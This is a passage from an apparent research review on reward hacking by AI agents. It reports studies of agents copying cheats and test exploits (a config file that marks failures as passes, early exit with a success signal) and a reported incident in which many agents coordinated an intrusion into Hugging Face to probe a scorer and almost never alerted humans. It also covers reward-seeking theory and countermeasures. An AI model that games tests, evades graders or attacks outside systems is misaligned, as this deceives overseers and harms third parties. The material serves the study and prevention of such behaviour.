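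Vaid also had an AI reviewer assign the labels. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them (59 of 172) cheated. It is unclear how many of these the example influenced, because GPT-5.6 Luna had cheated about as often with an empty file when its instructions explained acceptance, and much less often when they did not.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better, at least before the system had accepted the cheat. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labelled as accepted. A similar note in the shared file, placed above an honest teammate's code, made almost no difference.

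Seeing a cheat accepted on one problem could make agents more likely to cheat on another, but mainly within the same conversation. When agents went on to a second problem with an empty file, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This is consistent with the tendency coming from the text of the conversation.

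Vaid tested larger groups, in networks of 256 agents that could each see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network followed an instruction to cheat in every round, and no submission was labelled. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Whether a cheat spreads therefore depends heavily on the problem, and most of these experiments drew problems from the same small set of 17.

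Seeing teammates fail can also lead some agents to cheat, even without an example of cheating. When agents could see that code from six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none in a similar team with an empty file. The failures may have shown the agents that honest code would not pass.

### Exploits that pass from one agent to another

In Vaid's experiments, honest work could never pass all the tests. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied problems that were hard but solvable. They used reinforcement learning to produce two small models that often exploited the tests. Then, without changing the weights of 14 other models, they gave those models examples of the first two models' code as a reference for solving different problems.

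One of the small models usually added a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes. The other usually ended the test program early with a signal that indicated success. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as an exploit only if it contained a known method of this kind, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter test that blocked the method. This rule excluded code that contained such a method but also solved the problem.

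The table shows how often five of the models copied exploits after seeing ten examples from the first small model. The last column covers only problems where the model's first attempt failed. The model then received the error messages and could try again.

| Model | Exploits on the first attempt | Exploits while revising a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
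| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |

GPT-5.5 almost never copied the exploit on its first attempt but did so fairly often after failing. A test that allowed only one attempt would have missed this. Claude Opus 4.7 did the reverse, probably because it had already used the exploit to pass most problems on the first attempt, which left a small and unusual set of problems to revise. The rates for revised attempts also varied considerably between repeated runs.

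Most models copied the configuration-file exploit more readily than the early-exit exploit. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, while an early exit has no obvious connection to solving the problem.

They also studied chains, in which each agent learns from passing code written by the previous one. Suppose a small fraction $x_t$ of the passing code at step $t$ contains an exploit, and each agent sees $k$ examples. Under some simplifying assumptions, the fraction at the next step is approximately

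$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x_t$$

where $\theta_1$ is the probability that an agent uses an exploit after seeing exactly one among its examples, and $u_0$ is the probability that it passes when it has seen none. The chance of seeing an exploit is about $k x_t$, so each attempt produces an exploit with probability of about $k\theta_1 x_t$. Dividing by $u_0$ gives the share of passing code that contains one.

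For example, suppose that agents see five examples and have a 5% chance of copying a single exploit. If they solve 80% of problems honestly, the multiplier is about 0.31 and the exploit dies out. If they solve only 20%, the multiplier is 1.25 and the exploit spreads, even though the chance of copying it is still 5%. An impossible task is the extreme case, since the only examples that pass are cheats.

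The experiments partly support this. When Hu and colleagues used all the problems, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits along the chain. On problems that a model solved at most half the time by itself, exploits persisted in several chains and became more common in some of the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains. Reasons for the early exit also became more frequent and more persuasive in the code comments. The formula does not account for such changes, because it treats the chance of copying as fixed.

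In another experiment, a model combined the work of several agents into a final answer. That answer almost never contained an exploit if at least one agent had passed the tests without using one. Exploits remained more often when no agent had done so, especially with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Hu and colleagues' ranking of models seems to conflict with Vaid's, but the two groups tested different versions. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied accepted cheats and the only Claude model never did. In Hu and colleagues' first-attempt results, GPT-5.5 almost never copied an exploit, while Claude Opus 4.7 often did. Versions from one company can differ greatly, as the results for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Sonnet 4.6 show.

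The tasks also differed. Vaid's agents had to satisfy a visibly wrong test under a rule that forbade special cases. Such a rule can have a large effect, as it did on Sonnet 5.5 in Ghosh's experiment. Hu and colleagues' agents could solve some of the problems honestly, and their exploits required changing the testing process. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may therefore fail to copy an exploit because it does not understand it. Lack of understanding cannot explain the result for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the fault each time. The two experiments do not support a general ranking of companies by how readily their models cheat.

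### Recognising that a necessary tool is missing

In the tasks described so far, an agent could at least appear to succeed by cheating. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise when a missing tool makes a task impossible. For example, an agent that has to make a payment might have tools for looking up an account but none for sending money.

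To create such tasks, they ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on solvable tasks from four existing collections, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. This produced 1,036 tasks. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools.

Cheng and colleagues told each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and to reply "STOP" if it was not. Averaged over the four collections, GPT-5.5 continued anyway on 23.5% of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. In the hardest collection, which simulated customer service for shops and airlines over several exchanges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1%. Continuing used two to five times as many tokens as stopping.

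Larger models were not consistently better at stopping. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the largest continued less often than the smallest, but Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights continued more often than the version with 70 billion. The larger Llama model tended to offer partial answers or other approaches instead of stopping. That may be a reasonable way to help a user, but Cheng and colleagues counted any reply without an explicit stop as a failure to recognise the problem.

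Splitting the work between one model that planned the task and another that carried it out helped considerably. With Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, the average rate fell to 2.6%, compared with 57.8% and 24.3% when each worked alone. Changing the planner affected the rate much more than changing the executor. Cheng and colleagues think this is because a planner has to list what the task requires before either model uses a tool, which makes a missing tool easier to notice.

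A very low rate of continuing isn't necessarily ideal. In the sample that people checked, about 5% of the supposedly impossible tasks were still possible, so a pair of models that continues on only 2.6% is probably refusing some tasks it could do. Judging whether an agent refuses accurately also requires knowing how often it stops on tasks with all their tools in place.

A model that continues with an impossible task may answer directly instead of using the wrong tools. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases they had classed as correct answers to impossible tasks, and in 91 the model had used none of the required tools. They suspect that some models had memorised the answers, because the original tasks are public. The total number of correct answers to impossible tasks is unclear, because the counts they report match the number of tasks on which each model continued, whether or not it succeeded.

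These results provide little evidence about cheating, because the agents could easily refuse and had no faulty test to exploit. But they show that honest refusal takes ability as well as willingness. An agent has to notice that a task is impossible before it can report it, and many agents in this experiment failed to notice even when instructed to check.

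## Do agents pursue the reward itself, and what do they do when it is out of reach?

A model that cheats on an impossible task might be repeating a habit that training rewarded, trying to make the tests pass, or trying to get a high score from whatever grades it. All three can produce the same special-case code, but they lead to different behaviour once cheating stops working, so blocking a reward is one way to find out which a model has learned.

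### Does training on reward make reward the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a reinforcement-trained agent need not pursue reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. For example, an agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would count if it reliably skipped the pizza and took the reward. An agent could meet this definition without representing reward internally.

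The argument rests on how training uses reward. Under GRPO, for example, an attempt's score changes the weights, but the model never receives it as input. The update strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded attempt, and that processing may involve test files and error messages but not scores. Turner later added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which train a policy without a model of the environment. It therefore doesn't cover agents that plan ahead to maximise the reward they will observe, which Everitt and colleagues showed can gain by tampering. The claim is also contested for ordinary algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of them.

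Even if Turner's account of the update is right, some models may still aim at reward. A model that did so would tend to score well, and training would strengthen the aim along with the behaviour that earned the reward. Carlsmith distinguishes models that would pursue reward for its own sake from those that would pursue it as a means to something else. *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen's essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a wider family that includes reward-seekers. A reward-seeker aims for high reward on the current attempt. Other fitness-seekers aim to have each action reinforced, or to have developers keep them in use even if that means getting less reward.

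Mallen mainly argues that a single aim applies to every task, so every rewarded task can reinforce it, whereas a habit of editing test files is reinforced only in tasks that have them. A model with a hidden long-term goal could score just as well, but it would need an extra step of reasoning ("score well now, because that serves my goal later"). Training never requires that step, so it might fade. Mallen also says that training may produce neither kind of model, but instead a mix of narrower motives that together earn high reward, and that it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

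This suggests why a general aim might spread, but not how often it does. Training can reinforce reasoning about the grader only if the model already does it occasionally, and the same is true of exploits. Models now seem to meet that condition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting.

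### What each view predicts

Suppose a coding agent with fixed weights usually rewrites its tests. Its developers lock the test files and tell it, truthfully, that the tests no longer count and that a reviewer will grade its written explanation. In a second case, they tell it that nobody will grade anything.

| What the agent learned | Reviewer grades the explanation | Nothing is graded |
|---|---|---|
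| A habit of rewriting tests | Tries to edit the locked files | Tries to edit the locked files |
| An aim of making tests pass | Writes special cases for the tests | Writes special cases for the tests |
| An aim of getting reward | Ignores the tests and writes whatever the reviewer will like | Unclear |
| An aim of staying in use | Does whatever makes developers keep it | The same |
| The intended aim | Solves the problem | Solves the problem |

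These are predictions for idealised agents that believe what they are told, and a real model could have several of these tendencies at once. Still, the first column shows why closing exploits one at a time is less effective against a reward-seeker. An agent acting from habit keeps using the same method, and one with a learned proxy keeps pursuing the same target, but a reward-seeker switches to whatever it thinks now earns the score.

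A reward-seeker that is still in training should also abandon a blocked exploit faster than the others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also by Mallen, argues that such a model mainly has to update its beliefs about what earns reward, which might take very few examples. To a developer this would look like rapid extinction. But the exploit could return as soon as the model concluded that the old grader was back, because training would have changed its belief about the grader but not its aim.

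### The agent that ran past the coin

Højmark and colleagues describe the best-known test of a learned proxy, in which a video game agent earned reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. When Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin, the agent still ran right.

Throughout training, running right and going to the coin had brought the same reward, so no update could favour one over the other. Moving the coin separated the two behaviours, but the agent could still have reached the coin and collected the reward. An agent that aimed at reward and knew the coin supplied it would have changed direction.

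The result is good evidence against assuming that an agent pursues whatever its designers rewarded, but weaker evidence about reward-seeking in language models. The agent learned only from playing the game, so it had little chance to form any idea of a grader, whereas language models are trained on text that discusses graders. The test also does not show whether the agent was aiming to run right or doing so out of habit. Finally, the agent had stopped learning when it was tested, and further training with the coin in varied places might have corrected its behaviour.

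### Measuring reward-seeking

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published a method for measuring how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader could be a reward model in training, the scoring program of a test or a monitor in everyday use. Their definition includes models that want approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal.

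In one example, a model late in training was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like a stray block of data indicating that a "grader" rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

Such examples are easy to understand but unreliable as a measurement, because a model may distrust claims in its prompt or act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. The researchers therefore changed that belief directly by fine-tuning the model on invented articles, papers and textbook passages written as if a particular claim about graders were true.

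Suppose the documents state that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, over ordinary loops. If the model then writes more list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have concluded that users like them, or the documents may simply have brought them to mind. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained two copies. One read that the grader prefers feature $f$ and another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

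$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other authority, and the subscripts show what each prefers. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A general tendency to use list comprehensions raises both rates, so it cancels out of the gap.

The gap compares two influences, so it can be small even when the grader has a large effect. For example, if switching the grader's preference alone would move the rate by 50 points, and switching the developer's alone would move it by 45, the gap is only 5 points, assuming the effects simply add. It therefore helps that the researchers also set the grader against a made-up European regulation, which they expected to have little influence on the model.

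The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across three features of coding style, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When they compared two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed small and changed less. Reinforcement learning therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

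The same pattern appeared in two tests where a constraint blocked the honest way to finish. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it could not finish the task without it. In the other, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The early checkpoint behaved similarly under both beliefs, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on which belief it held.

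To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers turned to models with known tendencies:

| Model | What its training encouraged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 checkpoints | Capabilities, by reinforcement learning | Gap grew over training |
| gpt-oss-120b | Reward hacking | Mean gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Reward hacking, which it took up less strongly | Gap moved far less |
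| Three versions of gpt-oss-120b | Pleasing the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership | On short Python tasks, each favoured the authority it was trained to please |

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports that training models to reward-hack made them much more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. But Højmark and colleagues point out that hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped may be following a narrow habit, while a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it thinks good behaviour will earn a high score.

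The trend over training comes from a single run, before the safety training that released models normally receive. The fine-tuning could also change the model in ways that the comparison does not control for. The definition is also broader than Turner's. Following the grader's preferences about loops does not show that a model would choose reward over the task. Because the method does not separate wanting reward from using it, the results do not refute Turner, but they make it harder to describe late o3 checkpoints as bundles of habits with no regard for what is graded.

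### When there is no reward left to seek

None of these experiments removes the grader altogether. Mallen argues that a reward-seeker becomes hardest to predict when there is no grader. A model that learned to pursue high reward, which worked throughout training, may find overwhelming evidence in deployment that no reward exists, for instance that its developers do not train on deployed work. It may then start to reflect on what to pursue instead, and Mallen thinks it could settle on almost any goal, including an ambitious long-term one.

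The o3 checkpoints partly support the first premise, that models come to want reward. The second premise is that a model can be sure there is no reward, but it would rarely have good grounds for that certainty. Although many deployed models receive no reward, Cursor trains Composer on users' responses, and developers often build tests to look like real use.

Certainty matters more than it may seem. Let $p$ be the probability, in the model's estimate, that its current work will be rewarded at all, and let $r(a)$ be the reward that action $a$ would then bring. The expected reward is

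$$p \times r(a) + (1-p) \times 0 = p\,r(a)$$

Lowering $p$ shrinks the expected reward of every action by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. A model that pursued only reward would behave at $p = 0.001$ as it did in training. All actions have the same expected reward only when $p$ is exactly zero, and pursuing reward then gives the model no basis for choosing among them.

A model with mixed motives changes its behaviour sooner. If the rewarded action would bring 1 more unit of reward than an alternative, and the model's other motives favour the alternative by 0.1, it switches to the alternative once $p$ falls below 10%. What it does then depends on those other motives, and if they are mostly good, it may behave better when reward is out of reach than when it is available. Mallen makes the same point and expects real models to have mixed motives. Mallen also suggests that training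 might favour models that always act as though they are being trained, because any other model would slack off whenever it wrongly thought training was over. This pressure would be weak if models in training are never as confident that they have been deployed as they become after deployment.

So the argument holds only if the model is nearly certain that reward is gone or if its remaining motives are unclear. Its last premise, that such a model would reflect and adopt a new goal, has no direct experimental support. Mallen replies that this would only have to happen once if the model could pass the goal on to other copies through shared notes or memory, but that doesn't make the first occurrence more likely.

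Mallen also proposes a test for reward-seekers. Developers would honestly offer a model full control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward should do so even though this reveals that it is a reward-seeker, while one that wants to stay in use should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer.

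### What happened in July 2026

The largest known case of agents working on blocked tasks occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. For an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw cannot be used to retrieve the flag, so agents had no honest way to complete those tasks. The benchmark's developers had not intended this.

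Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95% of the activity to an internal research model and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar account. It describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the models as running under reduced safeguards and acting against the goals of their assigned tasks.

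OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking others for ideas. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had found a general cheat, a way to work out the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They had also read in their instructions that any method other than the intended one would fail. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so its scorer would have accepted the flags, and only the agents' mistaken belief kept the cheat from earning reward.

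The agents spent most of the following days looking for a way to make the scorer accept a flag obtained by cheating. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where agents hoped to find other runs of the benchmark or anything else that would show how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began on 11 July, over 90% joined. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined.

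### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons that appeared in each agent's reasoning. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
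| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was meant to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Roughly 60 of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution to find, so Fortune's (2026) description of the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets is only partly right. The two motives overlap, because records of other attempts could also show how the scorer behaved. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

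The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the message board, and none did so. Some reasoned that it was not their job. Others reasoned that they had no way to do it, but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though it were a responsible authority.

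The investigators describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but carried on with the rest. A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that had proposed it complied. The agent that vetoed the email appears to have been one whose work had helped start the attack. Overall, ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

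### How much the investigation can show

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers only about 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events took place. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that, according to OpenAI, the behaviour emerged more than two months earlier and was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

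The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had produced about 5% of the activity, to read them. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

The transcripts cover only agents that used the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands launched. Agents that had impossible tasks and gave up, or kept trying honestly, would mostly be missing. We therefore cannot estimate from the 700 attackers how likely an agent is to behave this way when its task is impossible.

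### Four explanations

The most distinctive fact about the incident is that the agents had a cheat that worked but withheld it because of what they believed about the scorer. This fits reward-seeking, which OpenAI and Apollo's definition says requires acting on a belief about how one will be graded. An agent that habitually submitted any correct flag, or whose goal was the flag itself, would have submitted the flag. An agent that cared about the task as its designers meant it would have reported that the flaw could not be used.

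Pure reward-seeking fits less well with how much the agents helped each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks to give others information about the scorer. Many of these agents had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and thought the scorer would disqualify them, so they had little to lose. One with a large budget left agreed to help after reasoning that its own prospects were perhaps already near zero. Another called off a risky experiment shortly before submitting because it judged that the danger to its own result outweighed the benefit. Both seem to have been weighing their own scores. But having little to lose doesn't explain why an agent would help, so something else must have contributed. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations.

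Task persistence is the explanation closest to OpenAI's early description, quoted in Fortune, of models acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write that company's account, likewise thought the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI called the main model a "highly-persistent internal model". Training that rewards success on long, difficult tasks could well teach a model to keep trying after every obvious route has failed. Persistence explains the length and scale of the effort better than it explains why most of that effort went into the scorer rather than the assigned programs. But in a benchmark, an agent can easily mistake passing the scorer for the task, so an agent trying to finish the task would behave much like one seeking reward.

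Imitation explains how the attack spread. Hundreds of agents changed course within hours of others' success, and a quarter of the sampled agents had an assignment from another agent. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat led most agents to copy it, which makes this explanation plausible, at least for GPT-5.6 models. But imitation cannot explain how the attack began, because agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they found the board.

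The design of the evaluation also contributed. Many of its tasks were impossible, and it threatened the agents with a check that did not exist. If the agents had known how the scorer worked, they could have submitted their flags on the first night and would have had much less reason to attack anyone, though they would still have cheated. The faulty test explains why honest work could not succeed, but it does not explain why so few agents said so, given that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time in Vaid's experiments.

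The four explanations are compatible, and the most likely account combines them. The agents had no honest way to succeed in the evaluation, and because they were persistent, they looked for another. Their beliefs about the scorer guided what they tried, and they used the message board to combine their separate attempts. It is harder to say how much of this was reward-seeking, because the agents never had to choose between what the scorer would accept and some other way of finishing the task. OpenAI and Apollo designed their method to create that choice. But OpenAI has deactivated the main model and barred its own researchers from using it, so for now they can test only GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a minor part.

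## Which ways of designing reward lead to better behaviour under a block?

The best-supported approach is to repair the environment so that exploits stop working. This cuts cheating sharply and barely reduces honest performance, but it works only for exploits developers have thought of. Developers can penalise the remaining exploits, limit what else a model learns from using them, satisfy its pursuit of reward in some other way, or ensure that honest work still earns some reward. The evidence for these other approaches is weaker and comes mostly from a few models.

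### Repairing the environment

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark gives 13 models tasks that they could do honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program, and records whether they take a shortcut. Thaman hardened the environment in four ways, separately and together:

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes that have to carry through from step to step | 5.2% |
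| Checks that the agent really did each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| A grader outside the agent's workspace that rejects badly formed answers | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Task success barely changed with all four measures, falling from 83.2% to 82.8%. If each measure removed its share of exploits independently, the four together would reduce the exploit rate to 1.3%, but the observed rate was 0.8%. Agents may sometimes switch to another shortcut when a single measure closes one, which would explain the difference, but the difference is too small to establish this. The 13 models' separately reported exploit rates average 4.6%, not the 6.5% baseline, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

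These rates count only exploits that match a fixed set of rules. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules hadn't flagged found no missed exploits, but future models may find exploits that the rules don't cover.

Hardening also doesn't change a model's tendency to look for shortcuts, which varies widely between models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but DeepSeek trained V3 further mainly by having it imitate examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. In the same environments, V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. This suggests that reinforcement learning makes exploits more likely, but the two models differ in all their training after the base model, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

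If reinforcement learning causes the behaviour, developers should fix environments before training. Thaman hardened environments only for models that had already been trained, so the evidence for fixing them earlier comes from experiments like Wu and Tang's.

### Penalising exploits

When developers can't close an exploit, they usually have a second language model penalise apparent cheating. Wu and Tang propose a method called Advantage Modification, which uses activity inside the trained network instead.

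The experiment used 80 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut. In one pair, the speaker is judged by the number of support tickets closed. In one sentence the speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything, and in the other the speaker plans to fix the problems. For 60 of the pairs, the network's activity for the honest sentence was subtracted from its activity for the shortcut sentence. The average of these differences is the "shortcut" direction $d$. This direction correctly separated the shortcut sentences from the honest ones in the remaining 20 pairs.

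During training, each attempt $i$ gets a shortcut score $s_i = h_i \cdot d$, where $h_i$ is the network's activity. Wu and Tang write that they read this activity at the last token of the prompt. All attempts at a problem share that token, so they presumably mean the last token of each attempt. They then compare the score with the others in the group:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\,0.1)}$$

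Here $\bar s$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_s$ its standard deviation. An attempt with a below-average score keeps its reward $r_i$. One with an above-average score gets

$$r'_i = r_i\,\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z_i}}\right)$$

and GRPO calculates the advantages from these modified rewards. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the main experiments used $\alpha = 2$.

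Suppose an attempt rewrites the tests, earns the full reward of 3.5, and has a shortcut score one standard deviation above average. With $\alpha = 2$, its reward becomes −1.6. An honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5, so the update reinforces the honest failure more than the hack. With $\alpha = 1$, the hack would still earn more, at 0.94. This probably explains why raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 reduced Phi's hacking rate from 84.0% to 24.9%. It could also explain why another version of the method, which subtracts $\alpha z_i$ from the reward, did worse, since the same hack would still earn 1.5, more than the honest attempt.

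Wu and Tang measured how often the model hacked when it could edit the tests and how often it solved problems honestly when it could not, so hacks could not inflate the solving rate. They compared both versions against a penalty from a judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, and against steering, which removes the shortcut direction from the network's activity while it generates attempts in training.

| Training | Phi: hacks | Phi: solves | Llama: hacks | Llama: solves |
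|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Steering | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, subtracting | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplying | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No write access during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplying version also reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B, and both models solved more problems. Its lead over the judge was modest, and a more specific prompt might have narrowed it, since the judge's prompt was deliberately general and didn't mention test rewriting. Removing write access worked much better than any penalty, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler. Their method is therefore most useful for exploits that developers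 can't prevent or describe in advance.

The formula has two weaknesses. With $\alpha = 2$, an attempt whose shortcut score is barely above average loses its entire reward, even if it solved the problem honestly. And because the penalty is relative to the group, if all 16 attempts rewrite the tests, those with below-average shortcut scores keep the full reward of 3.5, and the update reinforces them. Over time, this could teach a model to hack with less activity in the shortcut direction. Wu and Tang found that the direction hardly changed during training, but they only checked models trained without the penalty, which were under no pressure to avoid that direction.

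### Changing what a model learns from hacking

Developers who use inoculation prompting assume that a model will learn to hack and try to limit what else it learns. During training, they tell the model in a prompt that the exploit is allowed, and they remove the prompt afterwards. A model that hacks during training is then following its instructions, so training is less likely to strengthen a general tendency to misbehave.

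MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2025. According to Jose and Stastny, it was the most reliable of the countermeasures they tried against broader misalignment. But Anders notes in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a proposal published by Redwood Research, that some misalignment remained and the models still hacked after training.

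Attempts to repeat the result have produced conflicting findings. Jose and Stastny used a prompt telling models that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with prompts of this kind learned to hack but scored about as well on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

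Developers can use a protective prompt only in training they control. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to teach a model the same message beforehand, so that it would carry over into later training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when a prompt or a debate opponent challenged this view. It also rated its own hacks more positively.

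After reinforcement learning in the exploitable environment, however, the models trained on these documents were more misaligned than those trained without them. They scored 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents, with higher scores meaning more misalignment. The probability of a gap this large by chance is 0.008, the smallest value the statistical test can give with so few runs. The documents had already increased misalignment on one evaluation before reinforcement learning began, but the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that evaluation out.

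They suggest that the documents failed because the model already associated hacking with misbehaviour from its original training. To check whether documents can affect later learning, they wrote about 19,000 new ones that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. A model fine-tuned on these gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to hack, while learning to hack without them made little difference. The documents could therefore create a new association, though they apparently couldn't override one the model already had.

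Jose and Stastny used one model and one environment, and a developer's full training might include far more text. But their result is a good reason not to judge such training by a model's statements about hacking. Adding the inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning still protected the models trained on the documents, although one version of the prompt was unreliable.

Inoculation mainly defends against misalignment spreading from hacking to other behaviour. A model may still cheat when it is later blocked, because its training rewarded cheating throughout.

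### Satisfying the pursuit of reward another way

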